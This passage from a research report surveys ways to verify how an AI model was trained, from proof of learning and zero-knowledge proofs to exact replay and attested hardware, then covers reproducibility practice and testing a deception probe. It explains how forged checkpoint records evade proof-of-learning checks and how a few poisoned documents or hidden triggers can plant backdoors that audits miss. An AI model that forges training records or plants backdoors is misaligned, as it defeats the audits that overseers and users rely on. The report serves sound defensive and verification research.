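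Lower-precision number formats make the problem worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split Qwen3-8B-Base across four graphics cards instead of two. This should not affect the model's output, but some of its predicted tokens changed, and 18 times as many changed in a 4-bit format as in the usual 16-bit one.

Retraining also takes too much computing power to be a routine check. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, note that a government that retrained every model would need as much as all AI developers combined. Even if the weights matched, someone would still have to inspect the data, and there is far too much of it for anyone to read.

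Researchers have proposed several substitutes. All of them need the trainer's cooperation, and most need records from the training run, so they can't establish the training history of a model like Qwen2.5 from its released weights alone.

### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, have the trainer save the weights every *k* steps, together with the training settings, a list of the examples used in each step and a cryptographic signature of the data. The verifier loads one saved set of weights, *W*ₜ, repeats the next *k* steps and gets *W*′ₜ₊ₖ. The record passes if

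*d*(*W*ₜ₊ₖ, *W*′ₜ₊ₖ) < δ

where *d* is the distance between the two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance for rounding differences. To save time, the verifier repeats only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, since a fake record is likely to contain sudden jumps.

Jia and colleagues meant the method mainly for ownership disputes. They argued that a thief with only the final weights would need at least as much computing to fake a training record as to train the model honestly.

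That turned out to be wrong, partly because a forger can exploit the tolerance, δ. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the forger picks starting weights 10 units away from the stolen ones. The forger places 200 fake checkpoints on a straight line between the two, 0.05 apart, and adjusts the training examples so that training on them hardly changes the weights. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights barely move, so they end within 0.1 of the next fake checkpoint.

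Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that a verifier can stop this forgery by using shorter segments and a tighter tolerance. But they also found forgeries that need less computation and work under many settings. A forger who knows that the verifier checks the largest changes can also control which segments it checks. Fang and colleagues, who include several of the method's inventors, concluded that nobody can make the method provably robust without a better theory of how neural networks train.

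*SciCheck* (2026) adapts this idea for scientists who need to show that they trained a model as they said. The scientist publishes one hash covering all of an epoch's checkpoints and limits storage by keeping only the segments that the verifier later draws for checking.

### What a spot check can catch

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments, and the verifier repeats 50 of them, chosen at random after the trainer has handed over the hashes. If the trainer altered one segment, the verifier has a 5% chance of picking it. If the trainer altered 60, the chance of picking at least one is

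1 − C(940, 50) / C(1000, 50) ≈ 96%

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* segments from *n*. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a trainer who faked much of the run. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered segment, the verifier would have to repeat 950 of the 1,000.

An attacker might need only one segment to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would fill less than a tenth of a typical training step of Donaghy and colleagues' model, so they could all fit into one segment. The attack would work only if the backdoor still formed when the documents were packed so closely together.

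The 96% also assumes that repeating an altered segment always exposes it. If the tolerance for rounding differences hid half of the alterations, the figure would drop to about 79%. The effect of a few poisoned documents among millions of ordinary tokens could easily be mistaken for rounding noise.

### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues wanted a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. The trainer gives the verifier the data, the code and the saved checkpoints. The trainer must also commit to a random seed before training. This fixes the starting weights and the data order, which prevents forgeries that depend on a convenient starting point.

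The test uses the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just trained on. For an example *d* and weights *W*, Choi and colleagues measure

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on *d*)

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. For genuine records, *M* is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*, then slowly declines. If a trainer invents a checkpoint, the jump is missing.

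The verifier can also use the size of the jump to bound how much of the listed data the trainer skipped. It first measures the jump for unseen text and finds the level that 10% of that text falls below. Skipped examples should behave like unseen text, so 10% of them should also fall below that level. If the trainer skipped a share κ of a segment, those examples alone would put 0.1κ of the segment below the level. If only 2% of the examples listed for the segment fall below it, κ can be at most about 20%.

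This is useful against a trainer who falsely claims to have used certain data, such as safety examples. But a trainer who plants a backdoor uses examples that aren't on the list. Repeating a segment of the training might expose them, but that has the same limits as other spot checks. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any efficient test will almost certainly miss a change to a few examples, and they describe their methods as heuristics.

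### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its private data. The trainer first commits to the data and weights, much like publishing a hash of them, and then proves that each training step follows from the one before. The verifier checks a short proof without repeating any training. Forging the proof would be computationally infeasible.

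But such a proof takes a long time to produce. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image classifier from 2014. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give 22 minutes for the same system on a batch of only 16 images. Donaghy and colleagues' language model took 80,957 training steps. Even if every step were as small as one of VGG-11's, the proofs would take 2.3 years at 15 minutes each.

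Liang and colleagues get much faster proofs by proving a checkpoint's test score instead of how it was trained. The trainer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some test sequences, and the trainer proves what score the checkpoint gets on them. Producing the main parts of this proof took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking it took less than half a second. But the proof includes no training steps, so it doesn't show how the model got that score. It is useful when the weights are secret, whereas someone who has downloaded them can simply run the test.

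### Repeating the training exactly

Other researchers have tried to solve the rounding problem itself, so that a verifier can require identical weights instead of allowing a tolerance. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the trainer calculates in a more precise format than the final weights need and rounds after each intermediate operation. The rounding removes most of the differences between graphics cards, but some values fall so close to a rounding boundary that they can still round differently on different cards.

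Suppose, for simplicity, that the trainer and auditor both round to whole numbers. The trainer's card gets 1.4999, which rounds to 1, and the auditor's card gets 1.5001, which rounds to 2. If the trainer records that this value was rounded down, the auditor can round down too and also get 1. But copying every choice would cause new errors. If the trainer got 2.0001 and rounded down to 2, an auditor with 1.9999 who also rounded down would get 1. The trainer therefore records only the choices close to a halfway point.

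The trainer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints and combine the hashes into a single root, as in a transparency log. If the roots differ, they compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge can see who is right by repeating only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. The auditor, however, must repeat the whole run. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results on three types of NVIDIA card.

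Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn went further with OPEN-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens. Their software performs every sum in a fixed order, makes all hardware treat very small numbers the same way, and calculates each random number from a seed and a position. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of graphics cards, so an auditor can repeat any step of the cluster's work on one NVIDIA card, Apple computer or ordinary processor and get the same bits. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps.

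Excluding time spent on hashing, the training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than the same recipe in ordinary PyTorch, a standard training library. With hashing included, it ran about 6.7 times slower on the full cluster.

Repeating the run on one of the 48 H100 cards would take more than three and a half years, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check individual steps. Volunteers can cover the run in 80,957 replays if they divide the steps among themselves. If they choose steps at random, it takes about 243,000 replays to give any particular step a 95% chance of being checked. Donaghy and colleagues describe this scheme but don't report how much of the run outsiders have checked.

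Repeating a step on another manufacturer's hardware works a little like Wheeler's second compiler, because a fault in one manufacturer's chips should produce a mismatch. But every replay uses RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library of mathematical operations. If someone had secretly altered RepOps, the replays could all reproduce the alteration. A check closer to Wheeler's would need a second library, written by someone else, that gives the same bits.

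Rhyner and colleagues have since greatly reduced the computation needed for exact training of larger models, using the 4-bit format that caused many differences in their first experiment. Each number in that format is one of a few small values, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 6, multiplied by a power of two. The products in a sum are therefore whole-number multiples of a common unit. Hardware usually adds them in a 32-bit format, which can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. If the products, ignoring their signs, add up to less than 2²⁴ units, no partial sum needs rounding, and adding them in any order gives the same answer. That condition held for 99.2% of the matrix results in their test. CertiSum uses the fast hardware addition where it can confirm the condition with little computation, and slower exact arithmetic elsewhere.

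In a 200-step experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, AMD and NVIDIA cards produced identical weights. On models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, CertiSum took 12% to 61% longer per step than ordinary 4-bit training at the larger input sizes and up to 77% longer at the smaller ones. Because of that 4-bit baseline, these figures aren't directly comparable with OPEN-1B's. At the larger sizes, CertiSum was faster than the team's 16-bit training.

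This is the best evidence so far that exact replay could work at well over 1 billion parameters. But the experiment covered only 200 steps starting from Alibaba's finished base model, so it doesn't audit the full training run and can't show whether the base model already had a backdoor.

### Training inside secure hardware

In attested training, the trainer runs the code inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to tamper with. In the process Zingg and colleagues describe, the hardware hashes the training code when it starts and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The training code then records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the published files, without repeating the training.

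The verifier then has to trust the hardware manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the hardware's protection. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantee disappears if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one graphics card. According to Zingg and colleagues, researchers have shown attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning, but newer graphics cards with built-in protection may soon remove that limit.

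The table gives the largest model and the cost reported for each method.

| Method | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning | Small image classifiers | Over 140 times the storage of controlled rounding, for a low error rate |
| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | Pythia 1B, for the memorisation pattern | From 1.3% of the original training compute |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | VGG-11 | 15 or 22 minutes per training step |
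| Controlled rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | GPT-2, 117 million parameters, fine-tuning | The auditor repeats the whole run |
| Fixed order of operations (Donaghy and colleagues) | OPEN-1B, 1.61 billion parameters, full pretraining | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower |
| Exact sums (Rhyner and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters for 200 steps; timings up to 14 billion | 12% to 77% more time per step |
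| Attested training | Small models and fine-tuning | Some slowdown from the secure hardware |

### What fully open models leave on trust

Researchers can use the published data and pipelines of fully open models such as OLMo, Pythia and the newer Apertus 1.5 to test many things they could only guess about with Qwen or Llama. The published materials still don't allow an exact replay of the training run.

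They can search the data for benchmark questions or a suspected trigger. They can also read the code that loads the data, because an attacker can poison a model just by choosing which examples it trains on and in what order. With intermediate checkpoints, researchers can see roughly when a behaviour appeared, as Mao and colleagues did with OLMo 2, or repeat a short stretch of training and check that the result is close to the later checkpoint. The doctoral student could look for refusals in the pretraining data and check whether the refusal mechanism existed before post-training.

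None of this proves that the weights came from the published data. Rerunning part of the training will reproduce the weights only approximately, which leaves the same room for deception as in proof of learning. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test of memorised training order gives good statistical evidence that a model was trained on the listed data in the listed order. But if the developer had added a few hundred unlisted documents, the correlation the test measures would hardly change.

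Researchers must also trust that the published data contain no concealed poison. OPEN-1B's dataset has 332 million documents. A person checking one per second nonstop would need ten and a half years, and 250 poisoned documents would be about one in 1.3 million. Software can search faster, but someone has to specify what it looks for. Zingg and colleagues cite attacks in which the poisoned text doesn't contain the target behaviour word for word, and others that encrypt the hidden capability until the trigger appears.

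Exact replay doesn't detect poisoned training data. Gensyn took OPEN-1B's data from four public collections, mostly web pages, and did little further filtering. If an outsider had planted poisoned pages in one of those collections, the pages would be part of the declared recipe, and every audited step would correctly reproduce their effect.

Zingg and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. The developer would publish a hash of a large dataset and then use a public source of random numbers to decide which documents to train on and in what order. A dishonest developer couldn't be sure that a few poisoned documents would be selected and might have to add more, which would make them easier to find. Nobody yet knows how well this would work, and outsiders would still need a way to confirm that the developer trained on the selected documents.

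Third, researchers still have to trust that any models that wrote or graded the training data were sound. In Apertus's alignment stage, the model learns from answers that language models wrote, and another model scores some of those answers against a set of principles called the Swiss AI Charter. Publishing the answers doesn't rule out subliminal learning, and a perfect replay of the training would pass on the same hidden traits.

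### How much does openness help?

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) present outside scrutiny as one of the main benefits of releasing weights. They work at Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They argue that outsiders can look for bugs and biases, repeat experiments, and compare a developer's claims with what the model does, but they acknowledge that weights alone don't let anyone reproduce the training.

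Zingg and colleagues are much more doubtful, even about fully open models. They conclude that publishing the data and weights doesn't meaningfully help outsiders detect poisoning, and that users still have to trust the developer. They also question whether openness keeps developers honest. When a software company publishes source code, anyone can rebuild the program and expose a mismatch, but a model developer who publishes data faces little risk of being caught this way, so the deterrent may be weak.

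Tse and colleagues are right about claims that researchers can test on the file itself. If a developer reports that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests on some benchmark, outsiders can check by running the benchmark, however the model was trained. For claims about a model's history, and for carefully hidden backdoors, Zingg and colleagues are right. Their conclusion that outsiders have no practical way to connect weights with data also fits every major open model today. OPEN-1B is an exception, as they recognise, but it is a weak model, averaging 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B, which had ten times as much training data, gets 31.9.

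Zingg and colleagues focus mainly on security, but researchers also have to worry about honest mistakes. Openness is much more effective against those because nobody has tried to hide them. One example is the Pythia model that was probably trained on the wrong version of its dataset. A similar mistake in a model released only as weights could remain in the literature indefinitely.

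## How do researchers check their models now, and what should a study do?

Few research groups could replay a training run, but recording exactly which checkpoint they used takes minutes. There appears to be no survey of how often interpretability and alignment papers do this. The nearest count is from software engineering, where *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) examined 286 papers and found that 92% named their language model but only 16% gave an exact version. It accepted a date or snapshot label as a version, a looser standard than a commit hash. *Position* (2026) audited the assumptions behind causal claims in ten mechanistic interpretability papers, but did not look at model versions.

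### Six papers from 2026

A few papers can at least illustrate the range of current practice. A search for papers with commit hashes found *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tests probes as detectors of risky requests. A search for TransformerLens's weight processing found *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). Both searches favour papers with detailed reporting.

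The other three papers are hand-picked. They are *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026); *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), which tests whether irrelevant text sways a model's decisions; and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of character counting.

A dash means the paper doesn't give the detail where it describes its models and software. The detail may still be in the released code.

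| Paper | Repository | Commit | Precision | Chat template | Library version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Entanglement Wall* | Yes | Yes | 16-bit | – | – |
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | Yes | – | Automatic | Each model's own | vLLM 0.19.0 and 0.25.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Model name | – | 16-bit | Message roles only | Transformers 5.5.4 |
| *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* | – | – | – | – | TransformerLens 2.16.1 |
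| *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* | Model name | – | – | – | TransformerLens, no version |
| *The Communication Map of a Transformer* | – | – | – | – | TransformerLens, no version |

None of the six gives all five details in one place. The only paper with commit hashes turned up in a search for them, so the table can't show how common they are. Full reporting is feasible. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a clinical study, has a single table listing the repository and complete commit hash of every instruction-tuned model it used.

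The list in *The Entanglement Wall* shows why the full repository name matters. Its entries for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B point to "abliterated" copies, which other people had modified to stop the models refusing requests. Someone who knew only the short names would probably download Meta's and Alibaba's originals instead.

The same paper used a four-bit copy of a model and recorded the file's hash, but couldn't verify which revision the copy came from. It therefore warns that differences between the copy and the 16-bit model may not be due to quantization alone. Converted copies often lack a record of how they were made. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) checked the pages of 198 quantized models, and only 19 stated which release of llama.cpp, the conversion program, had produced the model.

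Researchers sometimes can't identify which version of a model's weights a hosting company is running. *Finding Icebergs in Language-Model Workflow* (2026) gives commits for the open-weight models that its researchers ran themselves. They also used gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-9B through a company's servers, where they couldn't see the revision of the weights. The paper doesn't present those runs as exactly reproducible.

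### What the loading software does by default

According to Hugging Face's *Models*, if a script gives the Transformers library only a model's name, the library loads files from the repository's main branch, because the `revision` setting defaults to "main". The developer can change that branch at any time, so the same script can load different files a year later. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that the model files had changed for about a third of the models it examined, often without a new version name. Some of those changes probably only added another file format.

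To pin a model, the researcher sets `revision` to a full commit hash. The setting also accepts a branch or tag, but the repository's owner can point either one to different files. Researchers who forgot to record the hash may be able to recover it from the name of the download folder, which the library names after the commit, according to the forum answer *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*. Keeping a copy of the files is safer still, since *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that an open-weight model can become unavailable.

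The default numerical precision also depends on the library. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers normally uses the precision named in the model's configuration file. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, TransformerLens loads models in 32-bit precision by default. Two researchers who load the same file with different libraries and keep the defaults can therefore get slightly different activations.

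The Transformers library may also rearrange the weights when it loads a model. For most ordinary models, it changes little beyond some names. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, it can stack the sub-networks' matrices into one large array. Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading* says the library reverses these changes when it saves the model. Researchers should still hash the downloaded files rather than the arrays in memory, which may be arranged differently.

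Older versions of TransformerLens changed the numbers themselves. For example, a normalisation step rescales the activity to *n*, multiplies it by learned scales γ and adds a learned shift β. The next layer then applies a weight matrix *W* and adds *b*. TransformerLens "folded" the learned values into that layer:

*W*(γ*n* + β) + *b* = (*W* diag(γ))*n* + (*W*β + *b*)

Both sides give the same result, but the right-hand side has a different weight matrix. For example, if *W* is the single number 3 and γ is 2, the stored weight becomes 6. The library also subtracted the average from the output scores, or logits. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2, which give the same probabilities.

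TransformerLens 3, released in April 2026, keeps the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. The change matters most for studies that compare weights directly or rely on the size of activations. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that some common analyses give wrong results on the unprocessed weights. A paper that says only "TransformerLens" doesn't tell readers whether it analysed the original or the processed weights.

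A researcher can compare the loaded model with the original as follows:

1. Load the same commit at the same precision in Transformers and in TransformerLens 3, without compatibility mode.
2. Give both models the same token numbers instead of the same text. TransformerLens adds a start token to text by default, even for models trained without one.
3. Compare the logits, which should agree except for rounding.
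4. Turn on compatibility mode if the analysis needs it, and compare the probabilities. The logits may shift, but the probabilities should still agree.

Rounding differences can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny error can send a token to a different sub-network. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that errors in the logits of one such model, Mixtral, had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision under the older loader.

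Agreement between TransformerLens and Hugging Face is weaker evidence with TransformerLens's new loader than with the old one. TransformerLens used to reimplement every architecture, so the comparison tested two separate programs. Version 3 runs Hugging Face's own code inside a wrapper, so any mistake in that code would affect both sides. Reproducing one of the model developer's published benchmark scores gives a rough check on that code.

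### Testing a deception probe

A correctly loaded model may still have had hidden training, but a study's design can make the result depend less on that training. Suppose a team trains a linear probe on one open-weight assistant, using its internal activity during honest and deceptive answers. The probe flags an answer as deceptive if the score *w* · *h* exceeds a threshold, where *h* is the activity and *w* is a learned direction. It classifies 95% of 200 new answers correctly. The team wants to write that the probe detects deception in language models.

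**Varied system prompts.** The probe might work only under the prompt the team happened to use. Gupta and Tanwisuth provide a useful design for testing this. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each with three levels of detail and three wordings. They then calculated

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *H* is the share of unsafe requests refused, *F* is the share of safe requests refused, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d*′ means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better. A lower *c* means that it refuses more readily. System prompts mostly changed *c* and had a smaller, less consistent effect on *d*′.

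These results depend on an automatic judge. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the 13 models being tested, supplied the first round of labels. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 69% of 105 responses, though agreement was higher on refusals, at 86% (18 of 21).

The probe could have the same problem. Suppose honest answers score 0 on average and deceptive ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 catches 84% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 16% of the honest ones. If a new system prompt adds 1 to every score, *d*′ is still 2, but the probe now flags half of the honest answers.

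Testing ten system prompts would require 2,000 answers, which a single graphics card can generate in hours. This check can reveal that a model's behavior depends on a default prompt, as in the Qwen2.5 project, but the team has to inspect the formatted text to confirm that its no-prompt condition has no prompt. The check misses any trigger that isn't in the chosen prompts.

**Contamination tests.** If the assistant trained on the public dataset behind the probe, the probe may have learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar. A continuation test on the dataset takes a few hours and detects word-for-word memorisation, but it can miss paraphrases and faint traces. Writing 200 new questions after the model's release takes a few days and gives better protection, though questions in the same style could still resemble the training data.

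**Planted behaviours.** A probe that finds no deception might be unable to detect it. To test this, the team can fine-tune copies of the assistant to lie about a chosen subject when a trigger appears, and see whether the probe flags those lies. The team also needs control copies trained on the same prompts with honest answers.

If the probe succeeds on all of *n* independently planted behaviours, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is the *p* that solves *p*ⁿ = 0.05. For ten successes out of ten, *p* is 74%. That bound covers only behaviours planted in similar ways. AuditBench's results varied greatly with how its team had instilled a behaviour, so at least two training methods are worth using. The test takes several days, or less with model organisms that others have released. It can't reveal a flaw already in the assistant, which all the copies inherit.

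**Replication across unrelated model families** catches results that hold only for one developer's models, but misses flaws that come from data the developers share. A probe's direction has no meaning in another model's activations, so the team would have to train a new probe for each model, which tests the method rather than the original probe.

Zheng and colleagues show how much testing only one model can mislead researchers. They asked models to choose between a cautious and a less cautious action, sometimes after the models had read about unrelated failures. Reading these accounts cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's share of less cautious choices by 31 percentage points but changed Gemma 4 E4B's by less than 0.1 points. A team that tested only Gemma would have reported no effect. Another Qwen model's share fell by 15 points, so even models from the same developer can differ considerably.

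The team also has to check which models each family was derived from, since a model's name doesn't always show this. Adding two more families would probably take the probe team about a week, since most of the code already exists.

**A fully open control.** One of the new model families can be fully open, such as OLMo, which adds little work to the replication. The team can search its published training data for the test questions and for text about deceptive AI, though the search can miss disguised text. If the probe works only in the original assistant, undisclosed training is a plausible explanation, but so is a difference in ability between the models. If the probe also works in the open model, undisclosed training could still have affected the original result.

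**Training a small model from scratch** lets the team control every training step and leave out suspicious data. A common estimate of the computation needed is 6*ND* operations, for *N* parameters and *D* tokens. A model with 160 million parameters and 3.2 billion tokens needs about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 8.5 hours on a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens would take two weeks on the same GPU.

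This design tests whether the pattern can arise without a commercial developer's hidden choices. It does not detect anything hidden in the web text the team collected. These models may also be too weak to deceive in any interesting sense, so a negative result would be little evidence about the larger assistant.

### What the team could claim

Each row assumes that the team has also done the checks above it and that the probe passed.

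| Check | Claim it would justify |
|---|---|
| Model name only | A probe separated honest and deceptive answers in a model downloaded under this name. |
| Exact checkpoint, software and settings recorded | In this checkpoint, loaded this way, the probe classified 95% of 200 test answers correctly. |
| New questions, continuation test and ten system prompts | The probe also works on questions written after the model's release, with one threshold for all ten prompts. |
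| Planted lies | The probe also detects lies that we trained into copies of this checkpoint by two methods. |
| Two unrelated families | Probes trained the same way work in three separately developed models, so one developer's hidden training is unlikely to explain the result. |
| One of those families fully open | The method works in a model whose published training data contain no copies of our test questions that we could find. |
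| Small model from scratch | A similar pattern can form in a model that we trained ourselves. |

None of these checks would justify claiming that the probe catches all deception, even in the original checkpoint. A trigger could make the model lie with a different internal pattern, much as Gaperon's trigger produced French while language probes still indicated English.

### Are the checks worth it for a small group?

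A small group might reasonably object that all this would use up its budget, when nobody has shown a deliberate attack on the models researchers study. Interpretability researchers already face other expensive demands. Barez and colleagues recommend testing claims for faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people, but concede that doing all five could be prohibitively expensive in large studies. A checkpoint with hidden training can pass all five tests, so they don't replace the ones above.

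The objection is a good reason not to begin with defences against sophisticated attackers, but it doesn't justify skipping low-effort checks. These catch accidents that have already happened, such as duplicated checkpoints, memorised benchmarks and an unnoticed default prompt.

A check is worth doing when the chance that it catches a flaw, multiplied by the time the flaw would waste, exceeds the time the check takes. If a flaw would waste 500 hours, a one-hour check needs more than a 0.2% chance of catching it. A 40-hour replication needs more than an 8% chance, or a lower chance if other groups would build on the result.

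The table ranks the checks by likely benefit for the effort they take. The times are rough estimates for the probe study, which uses an assistant with about 8 billion parameters.

| Rank | Check | Time | Most likely benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the repository, commit, file hashes, precision, chat template and library versions | Under an hour | Exposes changed or duplicated files and lets others repeat the study |
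| 2 | Read a fully formatted prompt and compare outputs with the original | One or two hours | Finds hidden default prompts and loading errors |
| 3 | Test for contamination, write new questions and vary the system prompt | Several days | Finds memorised test data and unreliable thresholds |
| 4 | Repeat the study in two unrelated families, one of them fully open | About a week | Finds results peculiar to one developer |
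| 5 | Plant the behaviour in copies of the model | About a week | Shows whether the method could have found it |
| 6 | Train a small model from scratch | Days to weeks | Tests whether the pattern needs a commercial developer's training |
| 7 | Scan the checkpoint for backdoors | Hours to days | Finds a few known kinds of backdoor |

The order of the checks depends on the claim. If the team wants to report that a model is *not* deceptive, planting behaviours should come before replication, because several insensitive probes could all miss the same thing. Scanning comes last, even though it takes only modest resources, because current scanners cover too few kinds of backdoor for a clean result to be very reassuring.

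Journals and conferences could require the first check without excluding small groups. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reviewers that missing version details usually call for a minor revision, rarely rejection. A group that can't afford replication can still publish its result if it limits the claim to the checkpoint it studied.
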